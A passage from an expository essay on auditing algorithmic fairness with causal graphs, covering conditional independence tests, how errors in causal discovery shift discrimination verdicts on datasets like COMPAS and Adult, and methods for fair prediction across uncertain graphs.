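With numerical attributes, the analyst can avoid splitting the records by assuming a shape for the relationships. The Fisher z-test assumes that they are linear with Gaussian noise, and checks whether the partial correlation r, the correlation left after removing the linear influence of Z, differs from zero:

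T = ½ |ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))| × √(n − |Z| − 3)

Each attribute in Z reduces the effective sample size by only one record, so holding ten attributes fixed barely weakens the test. But the test can miss nonlinear dependence.

Kernel tests make weaker assumptions. A kernel is a function that scores how similar two records are, and it lets a test check a very large family of curves at once. The kernel-based conditional independence test (KCI) first estimates the part of each attribute that Z predicts and removes it. It then checks whether any function of one remainder is correlated with any function of the other.

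Binkytė and colleagues recommend KCI for large conditioning sets and small datasets. That looks optimistic, because KCI first has to estimate what the conditioning set Z predicts about the two attributes, which is hardest when Z is large and the sample is small. In *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice*, He, Pogodin and colleagues (2025) trace KCI's frequent failures to errors in this step. When the estimate is poor, some of Z's influence remains and looks like dependence between the two attributes. KCI also needs a suitable kernel for Z to detect real dependence, but the same choice of kernel tends to produce more false alarms.

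### How errors build up over many tests

With a threshold of 1%, a test whose assumptions hold will find a dependence where none exists about 1% of the time. PC deletes a line as soon as one test finds no dependence, so a false line survives only if every test that should delete it fails to. The same rule makes it easy to lose real lines. If each test has a 95% chance of detecting a real dependence and PC runs 20 tests on the pair, the line survives only 36% of the time, assuming the tests are unrelated. Tests on the same records tend to succeed or fail together, so the true figure would usually be higher.

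A mistake can also spread to other parts of the graph. In the hiring graph, sex and the hiring decision are dependent but become independent given {A, I, X}. Suppose that in a small sample the first independence test misses the overall hiring gap between men and women. PC correctly deletes S — Y, but records that the two are independent without holding anything fixed. At the collider stage it therefore treats the test score as a collider between sex and the decision, and draws an arrow from the decision to the score. Another triple, A — Y — I, implies the opposite arrow, so the result can depend on the order in which the software visits the triples. The graph may then show the employer's decision causing the applicant's test score, even though all six lines are in the right place.

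### Why no CI test works for all continuous data

Larger samples make misses rarer, but they don't remove a more basic limit on tests that hold a continuous attribute fixed, such as income to the cent. Shah and Peters (2018) prove in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* that if a test keeps its false alarm rate to at most α for every continuous distribution in which S ⊥ Y | Z, it also detects any dependence at a rate of at most α, whatever the sample size. A test with a 5% guarantee therefore does no better than ignoring the data and rejecting independence at random 5% of the time.

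The proof hides one attribute inside another:

1. Take data in which S and Y are dependent given Z, and suppose that the test detects this more often than α.
2. Write out each value of Z in binary digits, and far down the expansion replace the remaining digits with the value of S. The change is too small to affect the test's result.
3. S can now be read off from Z, so knowing S adds nothing to what Z already tells us about Y. In the altered data, S and Y are independent given Z.
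4. The test nevertheless rejects independence as often as before, which is more often than α. This contradicts the guarantee.

(The full proof adds a little noise to keep the distribution continuous, and considers many possible hiding places to deal with oddly shaped tests.)

The theorem requires only Z to be continuous, so it covers audits in which sex and the decision are categorical but income or exact age is held fixed. It does not apply when Z takes only a few distinct values, because the analyst can then test within each group. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) also distinguishes a discrete Z, for which testing is possible, from a continuous one. This distinction matters less in practice when a categorical Z has so many values that each person is in a separate group, because a valid test then exists but can never detect anything.

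No payroll department hides an employee's sex in the far decimal places of their salary, so it is reasonable to rule out such distributions by assumption. Shah and Peters propose a test, the generalised covariance measure, whose assumptions are fairly easy to judge. The analyst predicts S from Z and Y from Z with any regression method, and multiplies the two prediction errors for each person to get R. The test statistic is

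T = √n × mean(R) / standard deviation(R)

Under conditional independence, T approximately follows a standard normal distribution if the regressions are accurate enough. Apart from some conditions on the noise, the main requirement is that the product of the regressions' two mean squared errors shrinks faster than 1/n. It is enough for each error to shrink faster than 1/√n, which many regression methods achieve when Z is a single attribute.

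The requirement becomes harder to meet as Z grows. Without further structure, at least one of the two relationships must have a smoothness of at least half the number of attributes in Z. If Z contains ten continuous attributes, that relationship needs roughly five well-behaved derivatives. Sparse linear relationships avoid the problem, but relying on them again requires assuming a shape.

The generalised covariance measure also tests only the average covariance between S and Y given Z. If a bank favours men in half its branches and women by the same amount in the other half, the average can be zero and the test will not detect the bias. Other tests can detect such patterns but are unreliable in other cases. Shah and Peters describe two attributes that are independent given Z but whose spreads both increase with the size of Z. Common tests of partial correlation have the wrong false-alarm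 rate in that case. So does a test of whether the residuals are independent, because large residuals in one attribute tend to accompany large residuals in the other.

### What one reversed arrow does

In the lender's data, disability and income are clearly related, but the causal direction is debatable because disability can reduce earnings and poverty can damage health. If disability affects income, income is a mediator, one of the routes by which disability affects approval. If income affects disability, income is a confounder, a common cause of disability and approval that the analyst has to adjust for.

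Together with the line that PC may or may not have deleted, this gives four graphs. The table shows what each implies, in percentage points. Positive numbers mean that disability lowers the chance of a loan.

| Line between disability and approval | Arrow | Direct effect | Effect through income | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | disability → income | −10 | +20 | +10 |
| Kept | income → disability | −10 | 0 | −10 |
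| Deleted | disability → income | 0 | +10 | +10 |
| Deleted | income → disability | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, nothing causes disability, so its total effect is simply the overall gap, 60% minus 50%. Giving disabled applicants the incomes of the others would move half of them from the low group to the high one, where the approval rate is 40 points higher. That accounts for the 20 points through income. In the second row the analyst compares people with equal incomes and averages over the incomes of all applicants:

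Σ_x [P(Y = 1 | not disabled, x) − P(Y = 1 | disabled, x)] P(x) = (30 − 40) × 0.35 + (70 − 80) × 0.65 = −10

In the third row, the total effect is the overall gap. Multiplying the effects along the two arrows would give 18 points instead, which suggests that this graph doesn't quite fit the data.

If income counts as inadmissible, the first graph shows 20 points of indirect discrimination against disabled applicants. The second shows none and, if anything, shows the lender favouring them. These two graphs belong to the same equivalence class, so more records would not help to choose between them. A larger sample would probably settle whether to keep or delete the line, though.

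### What happened on real fairness datasets

Binkytė and colleagues measured how much this matters on standard datasets. Besides PC, FCI and GES, they ran a fairness-specific method called SBCN, which draws an arrow from one attribute to another when the first comes earlier and makes the second more likely. When an algorithm left edges undirected, they computed the discrimination for every way of directing them within the equivalence class. In a simulation with six variables and 100,000 records, PC, FCI and GES all found the correct equivalence class, though it left three of the seven edges undirected.

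The COMPAS analysis used data on 5,915 defendants and treated race as the sensitive attribute, age and sex as inadmissible, and the number of prior offences as admissible. PC and FCI found a direct arrow from race to reoffending, while GES and SBCN did not. The total effect of race ranged from 5.0 to 12.5 points against non-white defendants. The effect through inadmissible attributes varied more. In one of PC's graphs it was 9.6 points against non-white defendants, and reversing only the arrow between race and age changed it to 6.4 points in their favour.

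I would discount that last result somewhat. Race and age do not cause each other, so neither arrow between them is credible. They are probably related because of who ends up in the records, which none of these graphs represents. Most of the variation on the Adult income data also comes from an implausible arrow, the one between sex and age. With PC and FCI, the effect of sex through inadmissible attributes ranged from almost zero to 18.4 points against women, depending largely on the direction of that arrow.

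Disagreements between algorithms are harder to dismiss. On Adult, the effect through education, which the researchers counted as admissible, reached 13.2 points against women with PC and FCI. With GES it was either zero or slightly in women's favour. On the German credit data, with 1,000 loan applicants, GES found no route from sex to default, so every measure of discrimination was zero. PC found four possible routes and a total effect between 2.1 and 7.4 points. On the Dutch census, with 60,420 people, PC and FCI allowed 17 routes from sex to occupation and GES allowed four, but the total effect was around 30 points against women in every graph.

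The total effect was fairly stable on the larger datasets, but its split between causal paths was often unstable. This is a problem for path-specific fairness, because the verdict depends on that split.

Small samples are also a problem with medical data. In *Auditing Path-Specific Fairness Across Causal Discovery Algorithms*, Nagesh, Khatibi and colleagues (2026) used the records of 299 heart-failure patients, with gender as the sensitive attribute and death as the outcome. They compared the results of four algorithms with a graph they drew up with a medical expert. The expert's graph connects 27 of the 78 possible pairs of variables. PC and FCI each found seven of those connections, GES found six, and a version of LiNGAM found ten. Few of the connections the algorithms found were false, as one would expect if the tests lacked the data to detect most relationships.

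Using FCI's graph instead of the expert's changed the direct effect of gender from −6.9% to +3.2% and the indirect effect from −4.5% to +5.0%. These sign changes are weak evidence because the standard deviations under the expert's graph exceeded 39%, which makes its estimates indistinguishable from zero. The reclassification of the other attributes is more informative. The study sorted them into confounders and mediators, following a coarse template called the Standard Fairness Model. Every mediator in the expert's graph except ejection fraction (the share of blood that the heart pumps out with each beat) became a confounder in FCI's.

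The standard deviations under FCI's graph were below 10%, probably in part because the graph left only one mediator to estimate. An auditor who saw only those figures might think the learned graph had produced a more reliable answer.

### Graphs from experts and language models

An expert's graph doesn't depend on the sample size, and an expert can often settle the direction of arrows that the data leave open. But the heart-failure study gives little support for using one expert as the standard. Nagesh and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark is based on a single specialist and the literature, and that it contains cycles, which a causal graph must not have.

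Language models are a cheaper source of similar knowledge. The same team tested them in *Graph-of-Thoughts for LLM Causal Discovery with a Fairness-Pathway Case Study* (Nagesh, Khatibi and colleagues, 2026). They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o mini the names and descriptions of 11 variables related to Alzheimer's disease, without any data, and asked for a causal graph. In the 19-arrow reference graph, sex affects a cognitive test score only through brain volume. The reference value for this effect is −0.57, with a 95% interval from −0.70 to −0.44.

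They asked for the graph in three ways, five times each:

- **Pair by pair.** The model judged each pair of variables separately. Four of the five graphs contained a direct arrow from sex to the test score, which the reference graph lacks, and one of the five gave an effect in the wrong direction.
- **Node by node.** The model listed the effects of one variable at a time. Two graphs contained the true route and three had no route at all.
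- **Whole graphs.** The model proposed three complete graphs, merged the best two and then revised the result. None of the five contained the true route.

Only three of the 15 graphs led to the same fairness verdict as the reference. The whole-graph method had the most accurate arrows overall but led to the wrong verdict in every run. In four of its five runs, sex had no arrows, so the estimated effect was exactly zero. This was partly because the revision step asked the model to remove weakly justified arrows. In three of the four runs that still had an arrow out of sex before this step, the revision deleted every such arrow. By the usual measures of accuracy, omitting the arrow from sex to brain volume is only one missing arrow out of 19, but it removes the entire effect.

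Algorithms that learned from 100 simulated records did little better. PC and two continuous-optimisation methods found no effect of sex. GES reached the right verdict, but through nine routes whose effects mostly cancelled out, and its estimate for the true route had the wrong sign.

GPT-4o mini is a small model from July 2024, so its error rates are weak evidence of what current models would do. The study also covers only one route in one partly simulated dataset. I expect newer models to get the effect of sex on brain volume right. But variable names alone don't show how this particular lender treats disabled applicants, or how people came to be in its records. One can check a proposed graph by testing the independences it implies, but that requires the same CI tests as before.

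### Limiting claims to what holds across plausible graphs

If neither data nor experts can supply one trustworthy graph, an auditor could report only what several plausible graphs have in common. *Causal Humility*, an October 2026 paper by Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues, develops this idea into a governance proposal. Auditors would disclose the assumptions that matter, leave their claims open to challenge from defensible alternatives, accept "unresolved" as a valid finding, and keep any action proportionate to the evidence. They would record this on a "Causal Card", which labels each claim as stable, assumption-sensitive or unresolved. Nobody has yet tested whether the cards change what organisations do.

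The paper's own example suggests that few causal routes may appear in every learned graph. On the Adult dataset, PC found a direct arrow from sex to salary and several indirect routes. GES found the direct arrow but no route from race to salary. FCI's graph had only one fully directed route to salary from the four attributes of interest, and it started at marital status. No route was fully directed in all three graphs, so the card reads "Assumption-sensitive / unresolved".

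This standard seems too strict to me, because the most cautious algorithm determines the verdict. FCI leaves an arrow open when it can't rule out alternatives such as a hidden common cause. That is weaker than evidence against the arrow, and we can exclude some of the alternatives ourselves, since a salary cannot cause a person's sex. But comparing three graphs may also understate the uncertainty. Binkytė and colleagues ran PC and GES on seven attributes from the same dataset, and neither algorithm found a direct arrow between sex and income. The choice of attributes and settings can evidently matter as much as the choice of algorithm.

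An auditor could still draw conclusions in several of the cases above. For COMPAS, the total effect of race was at least five points against non-white defendants in every graph that Binkytė and colleagues considered. For the Dutch census, the total effect of sex was large in all of them. Claims about the route, such as "the gap runs through education", usually don't hold across all the graphs. For the lender, even the direction of the total effect differs among the four graphs. The auditor could report the ten-point gap overall and the opposite gap at equal incomes, and explain that the verdict depends mainly on whether disability lowers income or low income leads to disability. This is more useful than reporting only "unresolved", because records that follow people over time could help to answer that question.

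The harder problem is who chooses the graphs. *Causal Humility* concedes that it has no general rule for deciding which graphs are plausible. A company that wants to avoid a finding of discrimination benefits from every extra graph on the list, since a single one without the unfair route can turn a stable finding into an assumption-sensitive one. The paper partly anticipates this. It warns that institutions may emphasise ambiguity to delay fixing a problem, and insists that a failure to establish unfairness must not become a claim that the system is fair. Somebody still has to decide who bears the burden of proof. If a regulator requires a new model's predictions to be fair under every graph on the list, the incentive changes, because each extra graph makes the requirement harder to meet.

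## Requiring fairness across every graph that fits the data

If a predictor is fair under every plausible causal graph, nobody has to decide which graph is true. But checking many graphs one by one may take too long, and requiring fairness under all of them may rule out every useful predictor.

### Training against several hand-written models

*When Worlds Collide* (Russell, Kusner and colleagues, 2017) starts from causal models that experts write by hand. The experts may disagree about whether an arrow exists, what the hidden variables are, or which paths count as unfair, and each view becomes a separate model. The aim is a predictor that is counterfactually fair under all the models at once.

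Taken literally, this requirement can often be met only by predictors that give everyone the same prediction. Suppose that the lender from the previous section records exact incomes. In one model, disability lowers a person's income by $10,000. In the other, income affects disability, so the person would have the same income without the disability. A disabled applicant who earns $25,000 must then get the same prediction as a non-disabled applicant on $35,000 under the first model, and as one on $25,000 under the second. Non-disabled applicants on $25,000 and $35,000 must therefore get the same prediction, and by the same reasoning so must those on $35,000 and $45,000. Unless the lender is willing to give some people worse predictions for earning more, the predictor has to ignore income.

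Russell and colleagues therefore tolerate small gaps. Let x(s) be the attributes that a person would have if their sensitive attribute were s. A predictor f is approximately counterfactually fair under a model if, for every person and every pair of values s and s′,

P(|f(x(s), s) − f(x(s′), s′)| ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ

The probability covers whatever the causal model leaves uncertain about the person. If ε is five percentage points and δ is zero, the lender's predictor can give an applicant with an extra $10,000 up to ten points more, because each model allows five.

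Training then minimises

average prediction error + λ × Σ_j (average over people of max(0, gap_j − ε))

where gap_j is the difference between a person's prediction and their counterfactual prediction under model j, and λ sets the weight of fairness. In their experiments, they choose the smallest λ that satisfies the fairness condition for 95% of people in every model.

The amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of causal models. For each one, the analyst has to fit the equations, generate counterfactuals for every person, and compute another penalty term at every training step. Once trained, the predictor can be used without any causal model.

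A simpler idea is to train one fair predictor per causal model and average their predictions. Russell and colleagues reject this because the average can be unfair under every model. A regulator may also want a limit on unfairness in the worst case.

They tested the method on law school grades and on COMPAS, with two causal models for each. As they loosened the fairness condition, the predictors became more accurate, and on COMPAS they clearly beat a constant prediction even under strict settings. In both law school models, race affects all the scores, and the models differ only in their hidden variables. The COMPAS models differ in whether certain arrows into the COMPAS score exist. So neither experiment tests models that differ in the direction of an arrow, which is the difference that reversed the verdict for the lender.

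An equivalence class can also contain too many graphs to model by hand. If the data leave ten attributes in an undirected clique, each of their 3.6 million possible causal orders gives a different graph. A class of that size requires working with the CPDAG or MPDAG directly.

### Sorting features with a partly directed graph

Kusner and colleagues showed that a prediction is counterfactually fair if it uses only non-descendants of S. Zuo and colleagues (2022) apply this result to every graph in an equivalence class. A feature is a definite descendant of S if it is a descendant in all of the graphs, a definite non-descendant if it is a descendant in none, and a possible descendant if it is a descendant in some but not all.

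We can sort the features without listing the graphs. Call a path from S to a feature T possibly causal if no arrow between any two attributes on it points back towards S. The rule is as follows:

1. If there is no possibly causal path from S to T, then T is a definite non-descendant.
2. Otherwise, take the possibly causal paths that have no shortcuts, meaning no edges between attributes that are not neighbours on the path. Collect the first attribute after S on each of these paths. These attributes form the critical set.
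3. If S has an arrow into the critical set, or if two members of the set have no edge between them, then T is a definite descendant.
4. If neither condition holds, T is a possible descendant.

Step 3 includes the second condition because two unconnected attributes cannot both point into S. They would form a collider, which would already appear in the CPDAG. At least one of the two edges must therefore point away from S, and the rest of that path must then point toward T. For example, suppose S has lines to X₁ and X₂, which have no edge between them but both have arrows into X₃. Three graphs fit, and X₃ is a descendant of S in all of them, although X₁ and X₂ are each descendants in only two.

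For example, the hiring graph's CPDAG has one undirected edge, S — I, between sex and hobbies, and five directed edges: S → A, X → A, A → Y, I → Y and X → Y.

- The training course X is a definite non-descendant, because every path from sex to the course meets an arrow pointing the wrong way.
- The test score A is a definite descendant, because of S → A.
- Hobbies I are a possible descendant. The critical set contains only I, and S has a line to it but no arrow.

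Zuo and colleagues build two predictors from this sorting. One, called Fair, uses only the definite non-descendants, so the employer would predict from the training course alone. The other, FairRelax, adds the possible descendants, so it would also use hobbies. FairRelax is counterfactually fair if hobbies influence sex, but not if the influence runs the other way. Fair is counterfactually fair in both cases.

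With 30 attributes, 60 edges and ten edges at S, the sorting takes at most on the order of 18,000 steps, which is negligible compared with the computation needed to learn the CPDAG.

Zuo and colleagues found that requiring fairness reduced accuracy much more than uncertainty about the graph did. They simulated 100 random graphs at each of four sizes and gave their method, Fair, the correct equivalence class and the direction of some of the undirected edges. With ten nodes, the average error was 0.621 for a predictor that used every attribute, 1.065 for one that used all the non-descendants in the true graph, and 1.137 for Fair. Most of the increase therefore came from giving up descendants, which counterfactual fairness would have required even with a known graph. The same was true at the other three sizes.

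FairRelax had an error of 1.031, and its predictions changed by 0.023 on average when S changed. Fair's predictions didn't change, while those of a predictor that only left out S changed by 0.200.

These results depend on having the correct class. When GES learned the class from 1,000 simulated records, Fair's predictions changed by 0.079 and FairRelax's by 0.084. Excluding the possible descendants made almost no difference, presumably because the learned graphs misclassified some descendants as definite non-descendants.

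### When the sensitive attribute has no causes

Sex and race usually have no causes among the recorded attributes. When this holds, every line at S must be an arrow out of S. Meek's first rule then directs the remaining lines on any possibly causal path from S without shortcuts, one after another, until the whole path points away from S. Zuo and colleagues prove that no variable is left as only a possible descendant of S, so one can find all the descendants by following arrows from S.

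Their argument also implies that every possible descendant of S becomes a definite descendant. In the hiring graph, S — I becomes S → I, and the employer can no longer defend the use of hobbies. So this knowledge never gives Fair an extra feature. It shows that Fair was already using every non-descendant of S in the true graph, and that every feature FairRelax added was a descendant of S.

Zuo and colleagues tried this on the mathematics grades of 395 students, with sex as the sensitive attribute and a class of graphs learned by GES. Only four features came out as descendants of sex: study time, going out, and drinking on weekdays and at weekends. Leaving them out raised the error only slightly, from 3.490 with all features to 3.509. The change in predictions fell from 0.761 to zero, but zero was guaranteed because they simulated the counterfactuals from a graph in the same learned class.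 The test therefore could not have revealed an arrow out of sex that GES had missed.

### Keeping every feature and penalising the effect

Dropping all descendants isn't always an option. In a dataset of 32,581 borrowers, with age as the sensitive attribute, the learned graph contained no non-descendants of age, so Fair would have had no features at all. Zuo, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Interventional Fairness on Partially Known Causal Graphs*, therefore let the predictor use every attribute and penalise the effect of S on its predictions:

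average prediction error + λ × distance between P(Ŷ | do(s), do(a)) and P(Ŷ | do(s′), do(a))

The distance is the maximum mean discrepancy, which uses a kernel to compare two samples of predictions.

To compute the penalty, they add Ŷ to the MPDAG with an arrow from every attribute, and prove that the result is still a valid MPDAG. The effect of setting S and A can then be worked out from the data if, and only if, no undirected edge joins S or an admissible attribute to any of the remaining attributes. In that case,

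P(ŷ | do(s), do(a)) = Σ_v P(ŷ | s, a, v) × Π_k P(v_k | direct causes of v_k)

where v stands for the remaining attributes and each v_k is a group of them that undirected edges connect. The directions within a group don't matter, because the formula needs only the joint distribution of the group.

The hiring graph fails the condition because we cannot determine the direction of the edge S — I from the records. Suppose 60% of men and 20% of women list football as a hobby, and listing it raises the predicted chance of being hired by 30 points. We hold the test score fixed. If sex influences hobbies, making everyone male instead of female raises the share who list football from 20% to 60%, so the hiring rate rises by 12 points. If hobbies influence sex, changing people's sex does not change their hobbies, so the effect is zero.

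For such cases, Zuo and colleagues list the possible directions of the undirected edges at S and A, and penalise the average unfairness across them. In this example the average is six points, which would satisfy an employer who tolerates ten, although the effect in the true graph is 12. An average of exactly zero would be safe, since it requires zero unfairness in every graph, but a penalty usually leaves some unfairness.

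Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Local Method for Satisfying Interventional Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graphs*, penalise the worst case instead. Their method relies on the fact that the direct causes of S are always a valid adjustment set for the effect of S. It is therefore enough to list the sets of attributes that could be the direct causes of S:

1. Include every attribute that has an arrow into S.
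2. Add any group of attributes that have undirected edges to S, as long as every two members of the group have an edge between them. Otherwise there would be a new collider at S.
3. If the graph includes background knowledge, reject any group that would create a cycle such as S → C → B → S.

The hiring graph has two possible sets, one empty and one containing only hobbies. Ten attributes in an undirected clique allow 3.6 million graphs, but only 512 possible sets for each attribute.

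For each set, Li and colleagues estimate the probability that a person has their particular value of S given the attributes in the set. They weight people by the inverse of that probability, which balances the groups, and use the weighted predictions to estimate an effect τ for each person. The predictor then minimises

average squared error + λ × max over sets of (average over people of max(0, |τ| − C))

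where C is the largest effect they tolerate. Training alternates between estimating the effects and improving the predictor. In the football example, the penalty would respond to the 12 points and ignore the zero.

### How much these methods improve fairness

Li and colleagues compared their method with the earlier ones on simulated graphs with ten nodes and on the Adult data, using the PC algorithm to learn the equivalence class. The table shows their results, with unfairness measured as the root mean square change in predictions when S changes.

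| Predictor | Error, simulated | Unfairness, simulated | Error, Adult | Unfairness, Adult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All attributes | 0.576 | 0.195 | 0.433 | 0.506 |
| All attributes except S | 0.587 | 0.150 | 0.436 | 0.409 |
| FairRelax | 0.653 | 0.142 | 0.607 | 0.209 |
| Fair | 0.747 | 0.128 | 0.611 | 0.187 |
| Average penalty (Zuo and colleagues, 2024) | 0.644 | 0.137 | 0.413 | 0.155 |
| Worst-case penalty (Li and colleagues) | 0.623 | 0.119 | 0.375 | 0.171 |

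The simulated results are discouraging for all the methods. Fair should have no unfairness, but with a learned class it removed only about 15% of the unfairness that remained after leaving out S. The worst-case penalty removed about 21% and lost much less accuracy than Fair. The differences between methods are small compared with the variation from one random graph to the next.

On Adult, the penalties reduced unfairness by about two thirds. But these figures come from a simulation too, because Li and colleagues measured unfairness in a graph they drew from a learned class, with linear equations fitted to the data. Oddly, their penalised predictor was more accurate than the unpenalised one with the same attributes. A penalty alone shouldn't improve accuracy, so part of the difference probably comes from the type of model or how they trained it.

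The Adult dataset is not a good test of whether one needs a set of graphs. Sex has no causes there, so its set of direct causes must be empty. If there are no admissible attributes, the average effect of sex on the predictions is therefore the gap between men's and women's average predictions, whatever the rest of the graph looks like. The same applies to race in COMPAS.

The set of graphs matters more for an attribute like disability, which can have recorded causes. Li and colleagues include one such dataset, with 32,593 students of the Open University. The predictor with all attributes had an unfairness of 0.088. Leaving out disability reduced this to 0.031, and the worst-case penalty reduced it to 0.024. In that dataset, then, most of the improvement came from a step that needs no graph. (Chikahara has since adapted the penalty to graphs over groups of attributes and tested it on the same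 data.)

### A network pretrained on many causal models

A neural network can also learn from examples how to remove the influence of S. A prior-data fitted network (PFN) trains once on a huge number of synthetic datasets. Given a new dataset, it reads the records as input and makes predictions without further training. *FairPFN* (Robertson, Hollmann and colleagues, 2025) uses this design for causal fairness. The user must specify the sensitive attribute but doesn't have to supply a graph.

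Each training example takes four steps:

1. Generate a random causal model in which S has two values and no causes.
2. Generate records from the model, including the features and an ordinary label that S may influence.
3. Cut every arrow out of S and recompute the label. This gives a fair label for each person.
4. Show the network the ordinary records, and train it to predict the fair labels.

Robertson and colleagues repeated this with about 1.5 million causal models, which took around three days on one graphics card. In effect, the network learns to approximate

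P(fair label | x, D) ∝ Σ_M P(fair label | x, M) × P(D | M) × P(M)

where D is the new dataset, M ranges over causal models, and P(M) is how often the synthetic data contained models like M. It therefore averages over causal models and gives more weight to those that fit the data. Unlike the worst-case penalty, this sets no limit on the unfairness under any particular model.

FairPFN has an advantage over Fair because it can still learn from descendants of S, for example by using the personal remainder in a test score. On the law school data, its predictions correlated with such remainders about as strongly as did the predictions of a model given the remainders directly.

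On 600 synthetic datasets, FairPFN was on the Pareto front 40% of the time, meaning that no competing method was both fairer and more accurate. Some of those methods had access to the true causal quantities. On the law school and Adult data, the average effect of race on FairPFN's predictions was below 0.01 under the causal graphs the researchers assumed. Individual effects on Adult could be much larger, with the paper giving a maximum of 0.2 in one place and 0.75 in another.

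FairPFN also has some serious limits:

- If S has causes, or if there are several sensitive attributes, it behaves like an ordinary classifier. It would therefore be of little use to the lender if income affects disability.
- It removes the whole effect of S and makes no exception for admissible attributes, so the employer could not keep the effect of sex on the physical test.
- With fewer than 250 records, effects of up to about 20 percentage points in either direction sometimes remained.
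- It protects only the attribute that the user names. On the law school data, it reduced the influence of race, but its predictions became more correlated with sex than those of the ordinary predictor.

The assumption that S has no causes also removes much of the uncertainty that the other methods face, because it determines which features are descendants of S once we have the right equivalence class. In addition, FairPFN needs no separate discovery step and can use part of the information in descendants.

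Pretraining on causal data doesn't seem to be enough without the fair labels. *Causal Pre-training Under the Fairness Lens* (Liu and Khalil, 2026) tested TabPFN, a general-purpose network that also learns from synthetic causal models but predicts the ordinary label. TabPFN was more accurate than the alternatives, but it improved fairness only moderately and inconsistently.

*Joint Learning of Factual and Counterfactual Worlds for Causal Prior-data Fitted Networks* (2026) describes two newer networks that estimate causal effects more generally. Do-PFN predicts the result of an intervention from the records alone. Use What You Know (2026) also accepts partial knowledge about which attributes influence which. An employer could specify that hobbies do not influence sex and leave the other relationships open.

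But according to *Temporal Causal Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Panel Data with Learned Reliability Signals* (2026), existing causal PFNs do not indicate when the data cannot determine an effect. A CPDAG of the lender's records would show an undirected edge between disability and income, so an analyst could see that the direction is unknown, but could not see this from a network that returns only a number.

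### When the true graph is missing from the set

A guarantee that covers every graph in a set is useful only if the set contains the true graph, and a learned class often doesn't. When Li and colleagues checked the adjustment sets that their method found in simulated data, precision averaged 44% and recall 27%. Even with half of the true arrows supplied as background knowledge, recall was only 40%. If the real causes of S are not among the candidates, the worst case over those candidates can be smaller than the true effect.

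Hidden common causes create a similar problem even with unlimited data. Suppose living in a former mining area lowers incomes and makes disability more likely, but the lender doesn't record where applicants live. A graph learned from the data will have an edge between disability and income. The worst-case method will adjust either for nothing or for income, when it should adjust for the area. Both papers by Zuo and colleagues assume there are no hidden common causes, and the method of Li and colleagues doesn't handle them either. The method of Russell and colleagues can include hidden variables, but only those someone thought to put in a model.

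Selection into the records can also produce edges that don't represent any influence. Suppose a graph learned from arrest records has an edge between race and age only because of who gets arrested. If an analyst specifies that race has no causes, the edge becomes race → age, and Fair can no longer use age as a feature. If the analyst adds that age has no causes either, no graph in the class is left, so something must be wrong with the learned edges or the assumptions behind them.

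Adding graphs with hidden common causes or selection makes the set more likely to contain the true graph. But each extra graph is another constraint on the predictor, and the lender's two models of income were already enough to make exact fairness useless. Background knowledge removes graphs, and with them constraints. As Li and colleagues supplied more of the true arrows, both the error and the unfairness of their predictor fell.

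## Learning a coarser graph or only the part around the outcome

An analyst can learn a less detailed graph instead of covering every detailed graph that could be true. The analyst can treat groups of attributes as single nodes, or look only for the direct causes of the decision and ignore how the remaining attributes affect each other. Both approaches can require far fewer tests, but each leaves some fairness questions unanswered.

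### Sorting attributes into confounders and mediators

The best-known coarse graph is the Standard Fairness Model, which Drago Plečko and Elias Bareinboim introduced in *Causal Fairness Analysis* (2022). Its four nodes are S, Y, a group C of confounders and a group M of mediators. S and C have arrows into M and Y, and M has an arrow into Y. S and C may also share hidden common causes. For COMPAS, the confounders are age and sex, and the mediators are juvenile offences, prior offences and the degree of the charge. For the Berkeley admissions, C is empty and the department is the only mediator.

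The analyst has to put each attribute in a group and decide whether hidden common causes link any of the groups. For a personnel file with 20 attributes, the analyst sorts 18 of them instead of judging 190 pairs. *Consistent End-to-End Estimation for Counterfactual Fairness* (2023) notes that the analyst must know which attributes come before the sensitive attribute and which come after it, but not how the mediators affect each other.

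That is enough to split a gap in decisions into parts. For a change from s to s′,

direct effect = Σ_c Σ_m [P(Y = 1 | s′, c, m) − P(Y = 1 | s, c, m)] P(m | s, c) P(c)

indirect effect = Σ_c Σ_m P(Y = 1 | s, c, m) [P(m | s′, c) − P(m | s, c)] P(c)

total effect = Σ_c [P(Y = 1 | s′, c) − P(Y = 1 | s, c)] P(c)

Any difference between the total effect and the observed gap is spurious, meaning it comes from the confounders. The arrows inside C and M don't matter, because the formulas use only the joint distribution of each group.

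The same formulas work for a model's predictions. *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs* (2024) uses the Standard Fairness Model to define a causally fair predictor as one in which S has no influence along forbidden routes and the same influence along every other route as in the original decisions. The second condition prevents a model from compensating for the lost influence by distorting an allowed route.

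However, the formulas can't separate two routes that run through the same group. In the hiring example, the test score and the hobbies are both mediators, so the indirect effect mixes an allowed influence with a forbidden one. *Fair Enough?* (2023) describes how Plečko and Bareinboim handle such cases by splitting up the groups. But the employer then has to know whether hobbies affect the test score, which is the kind of question the grouping was meant to avoid.

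Putting an attribute in the wrong group can change the verdict. For the lender, treating income as a confounder instead of a mediator turns the 20 points of indirect discrimination against disabled applicants into a spurious difference. This reverses the total effect, but the direct effect stays at ten points in their favour. So a mix-up between C and M matters a great deal for indirect discrimination and much less for direct discrimination. (The direct effect is exactly the same here only because the gap is ten points at both income levels. Otherwise the two formulas would weight the income levels differently.)

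Leaving an attribute out can do more damage. In the hiring example, leaving the training course out of both groups brings back the misleading sex gap that comes from the collider at the test score. An analyst might do this because the course is unrelated to sex, but putting it in C removes the misleading gap.

Attributes that the decision affects should stay out of both groups. For example, people might complain to the lender either because it refused them or because they are disabled and found the process hard to use. Among those who complained, disabled applicants would then be less likely than others to have been refused, even if the lender treats everybody alike.

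The method also assumes that the confounder group is complete. *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* (2026) explains that adjusting for the confounders gives the causal effect because it blocks every non-causal path between S and Y. *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs* lists the need for a Standard Fairness Model as a possible limitation and suggests bounding the effects when the model's assumptions are in doubt.

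### Learning a graph over clusters

In a cluster graph, the user groups the attributes into any number of clusters. One cluster has an arrow to another if any attribute in the first has an arrow into any attribute in the second. In 2025, Anand and colleagues published CLOC (causal learning over clusters), which learns such a graph from conditional independence tests on whole clusters. Chikahara uses CLOC as the first step of a fairness method.

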